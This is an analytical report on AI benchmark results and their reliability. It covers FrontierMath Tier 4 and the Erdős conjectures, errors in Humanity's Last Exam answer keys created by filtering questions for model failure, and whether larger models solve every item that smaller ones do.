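Overall scores on Tiers 1 to 3 can't settle this. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52% corresponds to about 151 problems, which could all be among the 165 that earlier models had solved. Claude Fable 5's 87% on version 2 corresponds to about 248 of the 285 private problems, at least 83 of which no run had solved by October 2025. But the review had since corrected up to 123 private problems, so earlier models could have failed all 83 because of errors in the problems.

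The test works better on Tier 4, where Epoch AI reported the new solutions as they came in. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared three expensive models in late 2025. Researchers entered the 48 private problems into the developers' web apps and graded the answers by hand. GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy did worse. A second run of GPT-5 Pro through the usual testing software also solved six, but only four were the same, so the two runs together solved eight. Because two runs of the same model differed this much, GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it is the better model.

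Before this comparison, models had solved eight of the 48 problems at least once. Together, the three models solved all eight again, and GPT-5 Pro solved a ninth in both of its runs.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* then applied the proposed test to GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. By then, models had solved 13 problems between them, and the best single run had solved nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 and four new ones, for a total of 15. Of the six-problem gain over the previous record, two came from greater reliability on problems that models had already solved and four from new problems.

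| Model that set the record | Best single run on Tier 4 | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| GPT-6 Astra (version 2) | 97.6% | all |

This division is useful, but whether a problem counts as new depends partly on how many times earlier models attempted it. If GPT-5 solves a problem 2% of the time, there is about an even chance that 32 runs will all miss it. If a later model solves it 90% of the time, the same improvement would therefore count as a new capability about half the time and as greater reliability the other half. For example, after GPT-5.4's first results, Epoch AI ran the unchanged model ten more times on Tier 4, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

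A model may also solve a previously unsolved problem mainly because it has a tool, rather than because it is better at mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one such problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Finding relevant papers is a useful research skill, but a model without web access could not have solved the problem this way.

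Knowledge of the test is another possible cause, since OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But there is no sign in the results that its models benefited. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and 50% of those it doesn't, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%.

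The proposed test would be more reliable if it compared the old and new models over the same number of runs, with the same tools, on problems that had not changed. One could then estimate each model's success rate on each problem. A rise from 2% to 90% would appear as a large improvement even if the older model had once solved the problem by luck.

Reading the attempts at unsolved problems can also show what the models get wrong. One Tier 4 author told Epoch AI that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption and didn't try to prove it. He had needed that proof in his own research, and attempting it might have revealed that the assumption was too simple. More attempts that start from the same assumption would not overcome this specific weakness.

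A correct answer doesn't always require the intended mathematics. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two problems by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, using valid numerical shortcuts he had not intended. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved Tier 4's last unsolved problem, which Pantone also wrote. According to 量子位, he said earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, but this solution was quite close to his own.

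Epoch AI once said on its page of sample problems that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, but models solved every problem in the corrected set within 14 months of the tier's launch. At least 18 of the problems that looked out of reach in October 2025 had no errors, and in less than a year models solved those that stayed in the test. Epoch AI has since moved on to questions that mathematicians haven't answered, such as the 68 in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

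## Benchmarks made of questions that models fail

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to be hard for specialists, but some other benchmarks include a question only if a panel of current models gets it wrong. Linguists chose the M-GATE sentences in a similar way. Immediately after this filtering, the panel's union accuracy is at or near zero, whatever the subject. Suppose a panel misses 1% of 70,000 questions in primary-school arithmetic. Its union accuracy on a benchmark made of those 700 questions would also start near zero, which would not show how hard arithmetic is.

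### How the filter collects wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys. The models miss all 50, because a right answer doesn't match the key. They also miss 190 (20%) of the 950 questions with correct keys. A benchmark made of the 240 missed questions has wrong keys for 50 of them (21%), about four times the share among the submissions. A perfect solver could score only 79% on it.

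In general, if a share π of the submissions have wrong keys and the panel misses a share *q* of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the benchmark is

π / (π + (1 − π)*q*).

A stronger panel makes this worse because it removes more of the sound questions but none of the questions with wrong answer keys. In the table, π stays at 5%.

| Sound questions the panel misses (*q*) | Sound questions admitted | Wrong keys admitted | Share of wrong keys |
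|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Models sometimes match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as its author. If they did so on ten of the 50 questions, the share in the example would be 17% instead of 21%. Human reviewers can lower the share further, but only if they work out the answers themselves.

The filter also distorts comparisons with models outside the panel. Suppose the panel is a single model that solves 80% of the sound submissions, and an outside model also solves 80%, including 57 of the 190 that the panel model missed. On the finished benchmark, the outside model scores 24% and the panel model scores zero, even though they are equally good. Anyone who computed complementarity from this benchmark would greatly overestimate what the outside model adds.

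### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 public questions from over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describes how candidate questions were filtered. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 answered every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also answered those without images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

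Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would fail, and about 13,000 (19%) succeeded. We don't know how many of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys. If 3% did and all of those succeeded, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000. The organisers also offered prizes of up to $5,000 per question, and a contributor whose answer key was wrong by accident was more likely to succeed.

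Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped reduce the 13,000 submissions to the final set. The organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full, so they could easily miss a wrong answer key.

The panel's models still scored above zero on the finished benchmark, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. CAIS and Scale AI attribute this to lucky guesses and to answers that vary between runs. A model that solves a question only some of the time can fail it during filtering and may then solve it later. CAIS and Scale AI therefore warn against treating small gains near zero as progress.

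### The outside audit and the reply

After the first release of Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers paid people to report errors. In April 2025 they announced a final version, which left out the confirmed errors and the questions that a web search could easily answer (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Models scored about the same as before.

Three months later, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail each question. According to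 The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, "HLE Bio/Chem Gold".

CAIS and Scale AI responded with their own review. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue that a single reviewer can overlook a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, so several reviewers should discuss each question and its author should be able to respond. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark, based on samples of 200 questions that students from leading American universities solved in full.

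They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in the literature. This is a fair defence of those answer keys, but it weakens the questions as a test, because a model could reason well from everything available and still miss an answer that depends on an unpublished result. Even the lower figure of 18% is large enough to matter when comparing models on the last 20 points.

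### What happened when the keys changed

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions using experts and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many repairs changed only the written explanation, which graders don't use, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The correct answer is 1, because the larger model accepts any word to which it gives at least as much probability as the draft model does. The original answer key gave "less than 1", on the grounds that different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers, so a model that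 applied the definition correctly was marked wrong.

We can estimate from the scores how many questions had a new statement or answer key. The repairs raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.0 percentage points on those questions and by 10.0 points on the full set of text-only questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The last column of the table shows each model's accuracy on the unrepaired questions, calculated using the 26% estimate.

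| Model | All questions, original | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

After the repairs, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the others, and the difference was large for the weaker models. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this pattern, because a sound question had to be hard for the panel to fail it, while a question with a wrong key could be fairly easy.

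Another possible explanation is that the repaired set leans towards questions that models answer well. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. The other questions also include the 689 unsettled ones, some of which probably still have wrong answer keys.

### From under 10% to over 40%

GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the original HLE in 2025, and the table above shows Gemini 3 Pro at 40.4% on its text-only questions. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original among its legacy tests and used a newer version, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. The three best scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard for that version are 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2% (Gemini 4 Argon). These scores can't be compared directly with those on the original, because the change in questions could itself raise or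 lower scores.

The rise on the original shows that later models could answer many questions the panel had missed. Some of the score could come from multiple-choice questions, which passed the filter even if one panel model answered correctly. But only 24% of HLE is multiple choice, so even if Gemini 3 Pro got all of those right, roughly 16 points of its score must come from exact-answer questions that every panel model had missed. The panel missed those questions because of the limits of 2024 models and some bad luck in single attempts.

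Memorised answers could also raise the scores, because the questions and keys have been public since early 2025. But a model that had memorised the original keys would have scored well on the faulty questions and lost credit when repairs changed the keys. The models scored only 8% to 20% on those questions before the repairs and gained 30 to 40 points afterwards, so memorised keys were probably not the main cause of the rise, at least for the models of early 2026.

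Some of the questions that models still miss on the original are hard, and others are faulty. A model that solved every question outside the repaired 26%, and matched the old statements and keys on the rest as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would score about 79%. The true limit may be lower because some questions remain unsettled. CAIS and Scale AI plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach what they call the "noise ceiling".

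The union of correct answers on HLE is harder to establish than the best score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has a correctness table for 19 systems and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of its cells contain a mark. That averages about seven systems per question, and some questions may have far fewer. So if the table shows no correct answer for a question, that is weak evidence that all 19 systems would fail it.

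### FrontierMath Erdős: nobody had solved any item

A benchmark can avoid errors in an answer key by using computer-checked proofs instead. In August 2026, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures for one such benchmark from the 652 unsolved problems on his website about Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of mathematical questions during the 20th century. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the benchmark, which states each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A model gets credit for proving either the statement or its negation, and a program checks every step.

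The negation matters because a conjecture may be false. Another Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, asks for objects such as graphs or algorithms that a program can test. An item is unsolvable if no such object exists, which Epoch AI estimates is the case for 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can earn credit for showing that the object doesn't exist.

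These conjectures were also filtered for failure, much more strictly than HLE's questions, since no human or AI had solved any of them. The union of correct answers therefore started at zero. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

| Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% |
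| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. It also disproved a third conjecture for $405, which was over the limit because Epoch AI didn't yet know the model's price and had set its budget too high. In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, the model solved that conjecture again and two more, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture.

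The disproof concerns a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, because the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^*n* for some large *n*.

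Another of the five, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. It is the claim that a network with enough connections must contain every tree, or branching pattern, of a given size. Adamczewski and Bloom call the model's proof "surprisingly short and elegant", so the problem had stayed open for decades even though a short proof existed.

Epoch AI made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three per conjecture, and all of them failed. GPT-6 Astra solved two of its five conjectures in only one of three attempts each. At that success rate, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so it may have been able to solve some of the 56 with more attempts.

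### Who solved the 17

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 17 in Epoch AI's own attempts by early September. Epoch AI credits OpenAI's October release of more than 700 mathematical proofs with solving many of the benchmark's problems at once.

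The 17 solved items are a union across all known solvers, with no common budget or number of attempts. They still show that at least a quarter of the items were solvable, which became clear within two or three months. Memorisation can't explain GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, because nobody knew a proof when its training data ended.

The number of solved items can be larger than the number of separate advances. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might solve several of them. Three other items are about the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. One item states that the answer is 5, another 6 and the third 7, so a proof of any one would settle all three.

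### Faults that a proof checker can't find

Lean checks whether a proof fits the formal statement, not whether the statement expresses the problem mathematicians meant. Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, it said errors might remain in these 18 and that it was looking for more experts to check them.

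An earlier experiment with Erdős problems shows how much wording can matter. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements and resolved nine, covering seven problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. One of the other three uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

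If a formal statement is too easy because it leaves out a condition, a model will probably solve it, and a mathematician who reads the proof can notice the mistake. Bloom has written informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, so those five statements are unlikely to have this fault. A mistake that makes a statement much harder than intended is more difficult to notice, because the item stays unsolved.

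Some statements may also be impossible to settle. A conjecture can be independent of the axioms Lean relies on, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the colouring problem. A filter that admits only unsolved problems would disproportionately select independent statements, much as HLE's filter disproportionately selected questions with wrong answer keys. Nobody knows whether any of the 68 is independent.

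A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean within the budget. OpenAI's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result missing from Lean's library. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, which mathematicians often accept as the final result on a problem for now. Some of the 51 conjectures without a listed solution may therefore be easier to solve on paper than under the benchmark's rules.

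## Model size and which items get solved

Most of the pools in the earlier sections mix small and large models. The small models would add nothing to the union if the large ones solved every item the small ones solve. This would happen if each model had a single ability that grew with its size, and the items were ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Each model would then solve every item up to its own level and none above it, so the union would equal the largest model's score.

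### One ability, one scale of difficulty

Item response theory, which exam designers use to analyse test questions, allows for some error. It gives the chance that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* as

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The guessing rate *c* is the chance that a solver who knows nothing answers correctly, about 25% with four options and near zero for a written answer. Ability θ and difficulty *b* are on the same scale. When they are equal and *c* is zero, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. With a very high *a* and no guessing, the chance jumps from zero to 100% at θ = *b*, and the sets of solved items nest exactly.

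When item discrimination (*a*) is moderate, random error alone can let a small model solve items that a larger one misses. Suppose *a* = 1, there is no guessing, the small model has ability θ = 0, the large one has θ = 1, and an item has difficulty *b* = 0.5. The small model solves the item 38% of the time and the large one 62%. If their errors are independent, the small model succeeds where the large one fails 14% of the time. On a benchmark made of such items, the large model would score 62% and the union of both models' correct answers would cover 76%, although the small model has no special skill.

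If models differ only in a single ability, the large model has the better chance on every item. Anyone choosing one model per item would always choose the large one, so the one-choice ceiling would equal its score. A single ability can therefore explain a union above the largest model's score, but not a one-choice ceiling well above it.

Under the formula, size should make a large difference only on items whose difficulty is near the two models' abilities. The models succeed 95% and 98% of the time on an easy item (*b* = −3), and 2% and 5% of the time on a hard one (*b* = 4).

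### The four Gemma 4 models

The Gemma 4 study by Garg and Sagtani tests four models from one family. The table uses their judge's marks, and we calculated the last column from their counts.

| Model | Score | Solved by this model but by no smaller one | Solved by a smaller model but missed by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50.3% | | |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 54.0% | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 63.3% | 13.1% | 14.1% |
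| Gemma 4 31B | 66.9% | 5.5% | 16.1% |

The largest model solved 66.9% of the queries, and at least one of the four models solved 83.0%, so 16.1% were solved only by smaller models. The 83.0% is about halfway between the 66.9% expected if each model solved everything the smaller ones did and the 97% expected if the models' successes were unrelated.

Random error could explain most of the difference from exact nesting. The Gaussian copula, which the section on MATH-500 used to predict all-wrong rates, is essentially the item response formula with a slightly different curve. If we set its correlation to match the overlap between the two smallest models, which both solved 40% of the queries, it predicts a union of about 80% for all four. A single ability with random error would produce roughly 13 of the 16 points. Garg and Sagtani ran the models at temperature zero, where a model always takes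 the most likely next token, so little of this error comes from variation between runs. The error includes everything besides difficulty that affects a mark, such as an item's wording and how the judge tends to grade.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of query.

| Source | Gemma 4 31B | Union of the four models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP (programming) | 98.8% | 100% | 1.2 |
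| MedQA | 88.8% | 97.0% | 8.2 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 72.5% | 86.6% | 14.1 |
| ShareGPT (chat messages) | 52.7% | 72.7% | 20.0 |
| MMLU | 58.3% | 79.5% | 21.2 |

Nearly two thirds of the 16.1 points come from Alpaca and ShareGPT, which have no answer key. An inconsistent judge could produce the ShareGPT gap even if the models did not differ. Suppose four equally good models answered every message, and the judge gave full marks to every answer on 24% of the messages, to no answer on another 24%, and to each answer with a 50% chance on the rest. Each model would score 50% and the union would be 73%, close to the real figures.

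On MMLU, the judge's strictness could account for nearly the whole gap. On at least 19% of the questions, the 31B model chose the keyed letter but did not get full marks. If a smaller model got full marks on one of those questions, the table counts it as one that only a smaller model could solve. Grading by the key would remove this error, but the three smaller models would still get some questions right that the 31B model missed, because their blind guessing would add about ten points to the gap.

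On MedQA the judge's leniency with the two larger models hides some of their errors and makes the gap look smaller.

### Equal scores, different strengths

A model's size can mean how many parameters it stores or how many it uses for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture of experts, which stores 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. E4B also uses about 4 billion but stores few others. The two take about the same time to respond (a median of 2.8 and 2.7 seconds), so comparing them gives an idea of what extra stored parameters add when the computation stays the same.

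| Source | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.8% | 84.4% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| MMLU | 47.3% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 81.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 98.2% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| MBPP | 80.5% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 88.7% |
| Alpaca | 66.4% | 69.4% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| ShareGPT | 47.8% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| All queries | 54.0% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 76.8% (on a sample) |

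The larger store helped most on medical questions, where the judge's score rose by 34 points and the exact-match score by 19. It added less than two points on chat messages. This fits the idea that a model needs parameters to hold facts, though the two models also differ in other ways in their design.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B have almost the same overall score, 63.2% and 63.3%, but very different strengths. Gemma leads by about 30 points on the two programming sets and by 18 on MedQA, while Llama leads by 11 on MMLU and 6 on Alpaca. The overall scores are close only because of the mix of queries. Llama solved about 2,000 more queries on MMLU and Alpaca, and Gemma solved about 2,100 more on the other four sources. With twice as many medical questions, Gemma would have had a larger lead.

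Some of these differences may come from the judge, which has the same weights as Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Llama's lead on MMLU is doubtful, since Gemma scores 77.0% by exact match instead of 54.5%. Gemma's lead on programming is more credible because it is so large, but the judge also graded the code, which may have given Gemma an advantage.

Within each family, larger models scored higher than smaller ones on every source, except for ties between the two smallest Gemma models on Alpaca and the two largest on MBPP. Across families, a smaller model sometimes scored higher than a larger one. Gemma 4 E2B, with about two billion parameters, scored 79.3% on HumanEval, while Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model about 35 times its size, scored 76.2%. Two years of progress in training made up for the difference in size on those problems.

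### The Qwen2.5 series

Researchers can test whether a larger model is more likely to solve each item by having models answer it repeatedly. Teng-Ruei Chen's data include 30 answers to each question from each of 11 open models, three of which are different sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | 7B | 14B | 32B | Union minus one-choice ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 0.39 |
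| MATH-500 | 74.4% | 77.7% | 82.6% | 2.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.3% | 35.9% | 38.2% | 0.55 |

The average scores rise with size on all three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the union exceeds the one-choice ceiling by only 0.55 points. This means that luck between runs adds almost nothing, but it isn't strong support for nesting. If the three models had chances of 28%, 36% and 38% of solving each question, the excess would have been 33 points. So on nearly every question, either one of the models succeeded almost every time, or at most one ever succeeded.

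A small excess doesn't show which model succeeds. The excess would be zero if the 32B model always solved everything the smaller ones solve, but also if each model always solved its own third of the questions and nothing else. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the trio's one-choice ceiling with the 32B model's score. Teng-Ruei Chen doesn't report that ceiling but has released the marks needed to calculate it.

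In the full pool of 11 models, the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, scores 96.3% on GSM8K and 82.6% on MATH-500. The one-choice ceiling, which is the accuracy from picking the best model for each item, is 99.0% on GSM8K and 87.7% on MATH-500. The gaps are only about three and five points, so smaller models seldom have a much higher success rate on an item than the largest model does. Teng-Ruei Chen also trained a simple router on 300 of the MATH-500 problems and tested it on another 100. It scored 79.7%, slightly below the 80.0% from always using the 32B model.

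On GPQA Diamond, nesting appears to fail badly. The best model, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and beats Qwen2.5 32B by 12 points. The one-choice ceiling is 32 points above Phi-4's score. The models ran at a low temperature, so much of that gap may come from lucky guesses that a model repeats in most of its 30 answers. Eleven blind guessers who never changed their guesses would have a one-choice ceiling of 96%.

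Training matters more than size among the smaller models in this pool. On MATH-500, four models with about seven billion parameters score 14.9% (Mistral), 36.2% (OLMo 2), 53.7% (a DeepSeek distillation) and 74.4% (Qwen2.5). Increasing Qwen2.5 from 7 to 32 billion parameters adds only eight points.

*Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) gives further evidence that smaller models fail consistently. It located the first mistake in repeated attempts by Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B at questions in science, mathematics and programming. The first mistake on a given question tended to come at the same stage each time, usually when the model translated the problem into mathematical form or carried out the solution. More attempts would probably repeat the mistake.

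### How long the models may think

A model's rank can also depend on how long its responses may be. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B at seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens per response.

| Benchmark | Best at 256 tokens | Best at 1,024 tokens | Best at 4,096 tokens | Union at 4,096 tokens | Missed by all four at every limit |
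|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | 98.4% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | 83.6% | 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | LLaMA 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | 78.8% | 10.1% |

The leader changes on every benchmark as the token limit rises, although GPT-OSS's final lead is not statistically significant on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Many of the changes reflect which models finish within the limit, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The smallest model also leads on GPQA Diamond at 512 tokens, but its score of 21.2% is worse than random guessing. Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length before answering, still ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA questions at the highest limit.

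Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the items that all four finished. At 4,096 tokens, this leaves 71 GPQA questions, on which GPT-OSS 20B scored 85.9% and Qwen-3 32B scored 64.8%. On MATH-500, Qwen-3 leads with 86.7%, so GPT-OSS had ranked first on the full set because it finished more often. The 70-billion-parameter model leads on neither benchmark.

The paper describes the items missed throughout as a "hard core" beyond current models. For MATH-500 that can't be right. The 13.6% is 68 problems, and the 11 open models in Teng-Ruei Chen's study, none with more than 32 billion parameters, left only ten unsolved after 30 answers each. Models this small could therefore solve at least 58 of the 68, given more attempts and a more flexible grader. On GPQA Diamond, eight blind guesses per question would also leave 10% unsolved. The 1.1% on GSM8K is about 15 questions,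 and reviewers have found far more faulty questions than that in the benchmark.

A higher limit sometimes seemed to turn right answers into wrong ones. LLaMA-3 8B got 19.1% of the GPQA questions right at one limit and wrong at a higher one, even when only finished responses count. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute this to overthinking. But they set the temperature to zero, and the limit only determines where a response is cut off, so a response that finished under one limit should be the same under a higher one. Services that run models often introduce small variations even at temperature zero, and these may be the cause. They would also explain why 86% to 94% of the items that showed this change did so for only one of the four models.

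### Larger models and easy items

Researchers knew before 2026 that larger models can still fail easy items. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and sorted the items by how hard people expected them to be. Difficulty depended on the number of carries for additions and the number of letters for anagrams. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for almost every model. But models that could solve hard items still failed some very easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items.

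Those models date from 2020 to 2023, before long reasoning became common, so the failure rates are out of date. The result is also weaker evidence against nesting than it may seem, because it shows only that people and models find different items hard. The models could still agree with each other on a difficulty ranking that differs from people's.

Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, contradicts nesting. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, documented 11 such tasks. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in an ordinary benchmark. They divided the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty and followed the results of 56 models. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again.

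One of the hard questions asks where heat *doesn't* flow from and to, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't" and 18% to the correct one. A model that knows nothing would give each option 25%, so a little knowledge made the answer worse. In a pool of models, the weakest may therefore get such a question right by guessing while a medium-sized one misses it.

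Part of the pattern comes from how Wu and Lo measured difficulty. They called a question hard if the smaller models gave the correct option a low probability. This selects many questions on which those models do worse than chance, so the very smallest models, which spread their probability almost evenly across the options, look better by comparison. The selection doesn't explain the later improvement of the larger models.

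*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five older benchmarks. Large models did better on 48.1% of the problems and small ones on 7.7%. Another 17.3% were solved by every model and 9.8% by none, so size made no difference on more than a quarter of the problems.

Hakim then asked seven models for short answers to the 115 problems on which small models had outscored large ones. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points and the small models' fell by 3.1, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. On the GSM8K and MMLU problems in this set, the large models moved ahead. He concludes that long responses had led the large models to wrong answers on problems they could solve.

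The experiment probably overstates this effect. Hakim chose the problems because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any new prompt should have raised their scores somewhat. But the same selection should have meant that luck inflated the small models' original scores, and those scores hardly fell, which suggests luck wasn't the main factor. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also below the 70 billion he used to define the group.

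Small models can also lose points because of answer format. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained small models to put their answers between markers for a program to find. On the hardest level of MATH, the program found no answer in 18.1% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 13.3% from a 3-billion-parameter model. Some of the advantage of larger models on hard problems therefore comes from finishing with an answer in the required format.

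Newer models also depart from the expected order on individual items. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on visual puzzles and shows the results for five of the puzzles. Only one model solved each of the two hardest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked seventh overall, solved one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked fourth, solved the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 missed both. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so these successes may have been luck. However, six of the nine wrong answers to one puzzle were identical, because the models had ignored a change described in the question.

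### Predicting success from an item's demands

A single difficulty scale cannot represent a model that is good at medicine and poor at code. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 scales, including ones for logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to pick out relevant information. A language model rates each item's demand on each scale from 0 to 5 or more. A tested model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, as in the item response formula without guessing.

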